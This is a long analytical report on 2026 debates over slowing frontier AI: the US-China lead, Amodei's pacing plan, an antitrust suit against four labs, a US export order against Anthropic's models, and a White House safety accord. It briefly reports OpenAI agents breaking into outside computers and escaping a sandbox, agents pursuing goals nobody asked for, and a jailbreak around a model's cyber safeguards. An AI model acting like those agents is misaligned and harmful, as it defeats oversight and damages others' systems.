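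Some rules may even lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and that marking chips so that governments can track them would help prevent smuggling. He argues that safety rules cost little, while selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in new compute from about thirtyfold to twofold. He finds it inconsistent that some people who oppose safety rules because of China, including David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, supported those sales.

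Alexander's numbers do not apply to a deliberate slowdown. A rule that costs almost nothing but makes a lab wait three months before training a better model uses up three months of lead, minus any delay it also causes in China. Alexander mostly set this case aside because the groups that want a pause are asking for one that includes China. But Amodei's plan would slow American labs before any agreement with Beijing, so the size of the lead matters for it.

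### What the lead is for

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and stopped distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. That lead gives democracies time to decide how people may use them. In the other, the United States has done neither, and Chinese labs are only a few months behind. China's government uses AI for surveillance and hacking, and its companies sell cheap, adequate systems around the world. Competition is so close that companies on both sides skip precautions and governments hesitate to regulate them.

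That last point fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a longer lead lets the leader take more safety precautions. But the point holds only if the leader uses the lead to improve safety. A country that spent two years becoming more dominant could end up ahead but no safer. Anthropic's scenarios also leave out important possibilities, such as a Chinese government that feels cornered by American progress, or an American lab that loses control of its own model.

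In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead refers to, how long it would have to last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, the United States might not be able to control it either. His questions are hardest to answer for a lead of a few months, but Anthropic gives one concrete example, its model Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software vulnerabilities on its own. If a Chinese lab had built a model like that first, Beijing would have had early access to it, and even a few months could matter because defenders would not yet have fixed the flaws.

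Other critics think the United States should not slow down at all. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country could win either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open model that everyone else builds on, and he thinks the plan endangers both. He writes that China already leads in open models and that Alibaba's Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months. If developing countries build on Chinese models, China gains influence over those countries. This is a real disadvantage of leaving the open-model market to China, but it has little to do with the pace at the frontier, because American companies could slow the training of their most capable models and still release weaker open ones.

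Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting models a year or two behind and trying to win by using them more widely, in factories, drones and public services. If the contest is mainly over adoption, the United States loses more from slow adoption than from slower training. Labs that slowed training could use some of the spare chips to serve customers, which would help adoption.

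Sacks doubted that the labs meant what they said. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the proposal was an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. This is a reasonable test of sincerity, but a company that passed it would expose itself to the Chinese competition that Sacks warned about.

### Beijing's reply

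On 9 September, China's commerce ministry responded to a joint advisory in which several US agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry accused the United States of seeking technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power. It promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but also said that China was willing to hold constructive talks. Stan's headline says that Beijing called Amodei's plan a Cold War script, and the article presents the ministry's statement as a response to his essay, but the essay came out three days after the statement.

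The state-run newspaper Global Times replied to Amodei himself, interviewing three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, found a contradiction in the essay. Amodei says a global slowdown needs China's cooperation, but also wants to cut off China's chip supply and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation.

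Xiao and Liu are right that Anthropic stands to gain, since cheap Chinese models compete with its own and it was about to sell shares. But that doesn't show whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous. A newspaper controlled by the Chinese government also has an interest in ending the controls.

Xiang's objection is harder to dismiss. Anthropic answers that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead and has more to bargain with. That could work if Beijing concluded that it couldn't win and preferred an agreement to losing. It could also fail, because a country that is behind may see a freeze as a way to keep it behind permanently. A large lead might frighten Beijing into spending more on chips or, as Katzke and Futerman warn, considering sabotage or an attack. There is little evidence either way. Controls that the United States would relax in return for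 a verified agreement would be more useful in negotiations than permanent ones.

### US–China talks

Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in late September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement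 gave few details.

If AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the government under attack might suspect a deliberate operation. A quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation. But the agreement only commits the two governments to talk. It doesn't limit what developers in either country may build, so it doesn't change how far American labs can slow down. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the channel but still asked the US government to keep the export controls.

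Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

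China has made broader proposals of its own. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. These proposals call for common safety standards, a large role for the United Nations, and more access to AI for developing countries. They also oppose technological barriers like those the United States has put up. China is therefore more open than the Trump administration to international rules, but none of the rules it has suggested would limit how quickly its own labs, or any others, may build more capable models.

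An agreement that did slow them would remove the limit that Amodei described. In December he said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). Verification would be difficult, because a government can hide a training run more easily than a missile test. Large data centres are easier to find, and chips that reported their location would help inspectors count what was inside. China has already objected to location tracking. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed it for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a back door. A verified freeze would require both Beijing and Washington to accept this kind of monitoring in their own data centres.

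## Four lab heads call for a slower pace, September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said publicly that AI development should go more slowly. Of the four, only Elon Musk had signed a well-known appeal for a pause three years earlier. Most of the new proposal depended on an agreement between competitors, which American law may forbid. Within a week, four of the labs' customers had sued.

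### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every important developer, and they asked governments to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but not Altman, Amodei or Hassabis.

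No leading lab announced a pause. Over the next six months Google released PaLM 2, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. None was more powerful than GPT-4, so these releases complied with the letter's request. Google went furthest against the request, saying in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, though he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out, and announced it publicly in July.

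Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models a gold mine of insight.

The signatories' answer to his question was that labs and outside experts should spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Amodei's plan also relies on outside checks and common standards. He is probably right that tests for dangerous behaviour would have found little in 2023, but the labs could have set up the standards and the auditors before they needed them.

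### What happened on 12 September

Pressure for a slowdown had been building since the summer. In July, senior employees of several labs signed a statement asking governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. AI agents at OpenAI then attacked computers outside the company, and in early September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. With the midterm elections 51 days away, Berkowitz writes, members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced systems.

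Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation, and the incident at OpenAI had shown a group of agents pursuing a goal in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and having outsiders confirm that the developer had done so, and he did not ask labs to stop training.

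An hour later, Musk quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." Berkowitz calls this a shock because Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 letter. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators and that pacing had been a main topic inside the company in recent weeks. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through but "the direction is correct".

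The four men endorsed different things. Altman made one specific promise, Hassabis approved of a direction, and Musk promised nothing. The head of Meta, the other large American developer, was not among them.

### The three steps of the plan

| Step | Who has to act | Would it limit how fast labs go? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each lab | Any lab, alone | No |
| Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace | Several labs, with government support | Yes |
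| Democracies seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states | Governments | Only under the most ambitious agreement |

Anthropic committed to the first step at once and called on governments to require it of other frontier developers. Its evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei named METR as an organisation that could do this, and compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

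Evaluators inside a lab could make a later agreement to slow down verifiable, though their presence alone would not limit how fast the lab trains. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each can see whether the other has slowed down. Outsiders with access to the training process could provide that information, but they would need to confirm that a lab was keeping to a limit without passing its technical secrets to rivals.

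Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, calls Anthropic's unilateral measures modest. He also says that no lab had previously committed to measures on its own, which overlooks Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. The unilateral commitments Anthropic made in September 2026 were therefore less demanding than that earlier promise.

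The slowdown comes in the second step, in which Amodei wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He did not commit Anthropic to any limit if the others refused.

For the third step, Amodei described increasingly difficult agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises. The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require developers to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei argues that countries would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to "only somewhat fast", and he compares the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers.

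There is no agreed unit for how fast AI improves itself, so inspectors could not measure it as easily as they could count missiles. Anthropic had already revised its definition of a dramatic acceleration twice that year. A government would also have to trust measurements taken in a rival's data centres, and Chinese officials and state media had responded coldly to Amodei's approach.

### The main objections

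David Sacks, who suspected the labs of regulatory capture (shaping the rules to suit themselves), had dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. No competition law stops a company from slowing down by itself. But a lab that did so alone could lose customers and staff to the other three, and if they carried on at full speed, the world would gain little time. A better answer would have been for each lab to take a smaller step alone, as Anthropic did with its evaluators, and say how much further it would go if the others followed.

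In June 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that companies should develop it in the open if they want it to be safe. In a January 2026 interview he said that predictions of doom were scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Nvidia earns more when labs expand faster, but his argument has some force. Developers do make models more reliable partly by building better ones, and outsiders find flaws that labs miss. Evaluators inside the labs would partly address his complaint about secrecy. His argument is weaker on timing, because investment in AI also pays for new capabilities, and Amodei worries that these are arriving before the safety work.

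Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, accepts much of Amodei's diagnosis but asks who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares based on a market it estimated at $30 trillion. In a newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he observes that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay the listing.

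Karpf's best argument is that bank supervisors have influence because a government can punish a bank that ignores them, while METR has no such power over Anthropic. Evaluators who can publish their findings have some leverage, especially over a listed company whose investors will read them, but they can't stop a training run. Amodei partly agrees with Karpf, since he wants governments to make the evaluators compulsory and writes that society must have a say in how people use AI. Until a government acts, though, Anthropic sets its own pace and chooses who evaluates it.

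### Whether a slowdown protects the companies that are ahead

Trent (2026) argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing frontier AI development would keep competitors out. He treats warnings about existential risk as marketing for Anthropic, and finds it suspicious that the essay followed several days of alarming AI news, some of which came from Anthropic.

Rules can protect large companies by adding costs that are as high for a small company as for a large one. Suppose evaluators, security and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026, but 10% of a start-up's $500 million budget. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models. A start-up would then pay for evaluators only once it was close to catching the leaders, when it would already need far more than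 $500 million for chips.

Whether a limit on the pace keeps the leading lab ahead depends on how regulators write it. If each lab may improve its models by only a certain amount per year, the leader keeps its lead. If no lab may go beyond a certain level of capability until it can show that its safeguards are good enough, the others can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress, which sounds more like the version that would preserve Anthropic's lead, but he gave too little detail to be sure.

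Companies further back can gain from a slowdown too. In early September, Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, so Google had a commercial reason to want the leaders to wait. Musk faced the same suspicion in 2023, when he signed the letter just after registering a competitor to OpenAI. The leader would want a slowdown that preserves its lead, while the others would want one that lets them catch up. This conflict makes it less likely that all four men were simply protecting their companies' positions, but it would also make the terms of a real agreement much harder to settle.

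### Why an agreement between rivals may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest US competition law, has prohibited agreements "in restraint of trade" since 1890. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or jointly cutting output, without considering whether they had benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to improve products more slowly could fall into either group, because it resembles a cut in output but concerns quality.

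Labs that agreed to slow down for safety could still break antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court replied that competitors can't defend an agreement by saying that competition itself is dangerous, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition. A lab that told a judge it had to stop competing on speed because the race was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

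Antitrust authorities have also acted against agreements to slow technical progress. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those companies delayed a technology that protected the public, whereas the labs would be delaying one they consider dangerous, but in both cases rivals agree not to compete on product quality.

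The law leaves the labs more room than this suggests:

- Each can decide on its own to slow down, even if it does so after watching a rival slow down.
- They can write common safety standards, as builders and electrical manufacturers do, provided that the standards aren't a cover for limiting competition.
- They can jointly ask Congress or the president for rules that would bind them all.

The legal risk begins when the labs promise each other a release date, a ceiling on compute or a rate of progress. The common standards in Amodei's second step are therefore much safer legally than its limit on pace.

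Which of these options would be enough depends on whether the labs are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, one company could slow down first, publish proof that it had, and hope the others follow without having promised to. That would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, where the labs would need a binding agreement. The Sherman Act is an obstacle to such an agreement unless the government provides it.

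### The lawsuit against the four companies

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. They want a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages, and they hope to represent all paying US subscribers.

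The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay partly for a service that keeps getting better, so a subscription is worth less than it would have been if the main rivals agree that progress should be "slower than competition would otherwise produce". They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a lab slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI could kill everyone, but thinks this becomes more likely if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

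The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe an agreement that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other three men's posts were the acceptance. The confirmation came on about 15 September, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind since August or early September. The plaintiffs also see the July statement by lab employees as an early stage of the coordination.

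The plaintiffs' case is weakest on what the companies agreed to. Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs need facts that suggest a real agreement, and similar behaviour alone isn't enough. Nobody named a speed, a date or a model to hold back on 12 September, and "Dario is right" contains no clear terms of an agreement. Lehane's statement is better evidence, but it leaves out SpaceXAI, and much would depend on whether the companies had discussed safety standards or release schedules. If the judge lets the case go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents that might show which they discussed.

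They would also have to show that the models improved more slowly than they otherwise would have. That would be hard because all four companies released new models within about ten weeks, and a lab's best defence in court may be that it didn't slow down.

The potential cost is still large enough to worry a company's lawyers. Suppose an agreement reduced the value of a subscription by $2 a month for 50 million people over a year. The loss would be $1.2 billion, and triple damages would make it $3.6 billion. American courts let successful plaintiffs collect the whole amount from any member of an illegal agreement. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion.

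*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that as of 3 October the court had not certified a class and subscribers had nothing to claim. The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because any public statement about slowing down together could now be cited in the next complaint.

### The waiver Amodei wanted

Amodei had anticipated this problem. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the talks between labs, or at least enabled them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. The plaintiffs argue that he made this request because he knew coordination was legally risky, and they point out that neither Congress nor any agency has granted an exemption.

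Altman disagreed with Amodei, welcoming the idea of federal safety requirements but saying OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before it began, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs see going ahead anyway as evidence of intent. Altman and Amodei were probably both right, but about different steps. OpenAI can admit evaluators and test its models for longer without anyone's permission, but it can't agree with Anthropic on when each will train its next model without legal risk.

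Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". That suspicion is fair if companies use the lack of an exemption as an excuse for not doing things they could already do alone. Employees also don't need an exemption to discuss how to detect a deceptive model. The suspicion is less fair to a proposal that includes a common limit on speed, because such a limit would expose the labs to serious legal risk without government approval.

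How well a waiver protected the companies would depend on its form. The Justice Department can tell companies in a letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Either an exemption or an agreement under the Act would require political support. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, though he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies later that month.

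An American waiver would also not change European law. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. The only soft safe harbour for standards written by competitors is for sustainability standards. All four labs sell in Europe, so the EU could investigate them even if the US government approved their agreement.

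### What the labs did afterwards

| Lab | What its head endorsed | What the lab did by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The whole plan, with evaluators at once | Released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, then delayed its next large training run |
| OpenAI | A slower pace, and evaluators like Anthropic's | Paused some training in late September, released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| SpaceXAI | Amodei's essay, in three words | Released Grok 4.7 in late September |
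| Google DeepMind | The direction of the plan | Released four models in seven weeks, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon in November |

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 less than three weeks after Musk's post. The model had a larger base model and longer training, the usual way to increase capabilities. Musk had not promised to slow down, and nothing the company announced with the model suggested that it was doing so.

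Google DeepMind's four releases all came after Hassabis endorsed the plan, about 16 days apart on average. Over the summer, by Fortune's count, Google had released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, or about one every 35 days. The two counts cover different kinds of models, so they don't prove that Google sped up, but they show no sign of a slower schedule.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. According to a Fortune headline of 26 September, it stopped some training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a sandbox. Pausing after a failure is a lower standard than pacing, which should give a lab time to prevent failures. The company also had a new flagship model on sale less than three months after Altman's post.

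Anthropic also replaced its best model in November. It later delayed a training run, which was the closest step to Amodei's proposal that any of the four labs announced. But Anthropic made that decision alone, and the delay lasted weeks rather than the year or two he had hoped for.

Release dates are an imperfect test of whether the labs slowed down. Labs spend months building a large model, so they had probably done much of the work on the autumn's models before 12 September. A slowdown that began that day might not show up in releases until 2027. The labs could have immediately changed how long they tested a finished model before selling it, which was the part of Amodei's definition of pacing that each could carry out alone. None of the four gave the public a way to compare its testing time before and after the essay.

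The limit on pace that the second step called for had not appeared by the end of November. In his follow-up essay, Amodei instead set out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz counts five, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei's request that lawmakers set this limit suggests that the labs had not agreed on one themselves.

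## What the US government did in June and September 2026

A government can set one limit for every developer in the country and punish anyone who breaks it, which the labs could not do among themselves. In 2026 the Trump administration did much less than that. In June it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two best models, and the order took both models off the market for nearly three weeks. In September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Neither measure limited how quickly anyone could train a better model.

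### The aim of winning the race

The White House published *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan, in July 2025. It opened with a statement by President Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan had three parts: faster innovation, more data centres and power plants, and a foreign policy that included selling American AI to allies. It also told agencies to test frontier models for national security risks, but it did not call for building AI more slowly.

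The administration had already started removing rules. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a 2023 order by President Biden that required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes that order as protecting innovation from inconsistent and costly rules.

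On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the first sign that his administration was also concerned about the security risks of advanced AI. In the text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the administration still refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but it adds that advanced AI creates new national security problems. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. According to the consultancy EY, White House officials and the industry had both raised the order's possible effect on innovation. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes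 AI framework, official says* reports that officials had finished the detailed framework for these reviews by early August.

Even a compulsory review of this kind would do little to slow AI down. If every developer waited 30 days before each release, models would reach the public a month later but just as often, because a lab can train its next model while officials test the last one. The review could still prevent harm, because infrastructure operators could use the month to fix the weaknesses that a new model finds in their software.

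The September calls for a slower pace did not change Trump's position. On 29 September he again vowed not to "stifle" AI, which he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The June order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It limited Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to selected users because of its hacking abilities. The company received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

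Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. American citizens could legally have kept using the models, and CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

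A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, which runs the country's export controls. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce can act quickly because it can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, as it did when it stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China in 2025. US rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

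Answering a foreigner's questions over the internet is less clearly an export, since the model's weights never leave the data centre. A month earlier, Anthropic had complained that the chip controls did not stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely. The government now took a much broader view of its powers over models. Anthropic complied with the order while asking for it to be lifted, so no court had to decide whether that view was right.

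The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

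If that was all the evidence, the order was hard to justify. Anthropic pointed out that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to its competitors would stop nearly all new releases. It also said that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had found a method that unlocked the model's hacking abilities in general. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have had information that it did not share. The government's worry was also plausible, because Anthropic itself had withheld an earlier Mythos model in April over its ability to find vulnerabilities.

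Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that officials had not followed a fair, transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that the order came ten days after Trump set up voluntary reviews for developers. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models. There is no proof in this that the order was a punishment, but it was difficult to rule out because the order had a single target and the reason for it was secret.

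The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return the next day. Customers had been without the models for about nineteen days.

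*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the order a reversal in its headline. It was a reversal, because the administration had promised to leave AI companies alone and to sell their products to allies, yet British and Japanese customers lost access along with everyone else. But the order was compatible with trying to win a race, because a government that wants to stay ahead has a reason to keep a powerful model away from foreigners while its developer builds a better one.

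### What changed while the models were off the market

For nineteen days, one leading lab could not sell its best product while its rivals could still sell theirs. This is the closest thing to an experiment on what a lab loses when it holds back alone, though it tested only a pause in sales.

Customers had to act quickly because many businesses build a model into their own software, where a change at Anthropic could break a sales tool or a coding system. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every product that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including automated agents, and to disable those connections or send the work to another model. Companies with foreign staff also had to consider who could reach the models indirectly. The order gave customers a reason not to depend on a single frontier model, and Greenberg Traurig recommended preparing for similar controls on other developers' models.

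The withdrawal of Fable 5 covered nineteen days, about a fifth, of the second quarter, but Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter, to $11.6 billion, and kept growing in the third. If Fable 5 would have supplied a tenth of revenue in those nineteen days, the loss would have been around $240 million at the quarter's average of $127 million a day, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The loss would have been smaller if some customers moved to an older Claude model.

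The loss was probably small because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for many businesses to rely on it. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for six months would hurt much more. Quarterly totals also don't show how many customers waited and how many left for a competitor, and revenue was growing so fast that it could have hidden many departures.

Anthropic also kept its technical position, with Artificial Analysis still ranking it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceXAI in August. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, came within three points of Fable 5 in July, but Moonshot would have done most of the work on that model before the American order. Three weeks is too short to show whether rivals speed up when a competitor stops, because training a new model in response would take longer. Rivals would also have had little reason to start if they expected Fable 5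 to return.

The order restricted access to two finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training, and Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.1, on sale by late September. Some research may have slowed, because labs use their best models to write code and run experiments, and foreign employees could no longer use these two. But the chips that would have served Fable 5's customers were free for other work. If Anthropic used any of them for training, the ban could have sped up its next model a little.

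A ban on sales is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on training. It protects the public from models that are dangerous in the hands of their users, but does much less about models that are dangerous inside the lab or AI systems that build better ones. Those last two dangers prompted the September calls for a slowdown.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, seventeen days after the four lab heads endorsed a slower pace, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. There they signed an accord named after the term Trump now wants the government to use for all AI. The signatories were Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

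Zuckerberg, who had not joined the calls for a slowdown, was the main author. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea came from Zuckerberg's conversation with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at the state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but neither company signed.

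The text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
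2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had dared the labs to slow down on their own, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

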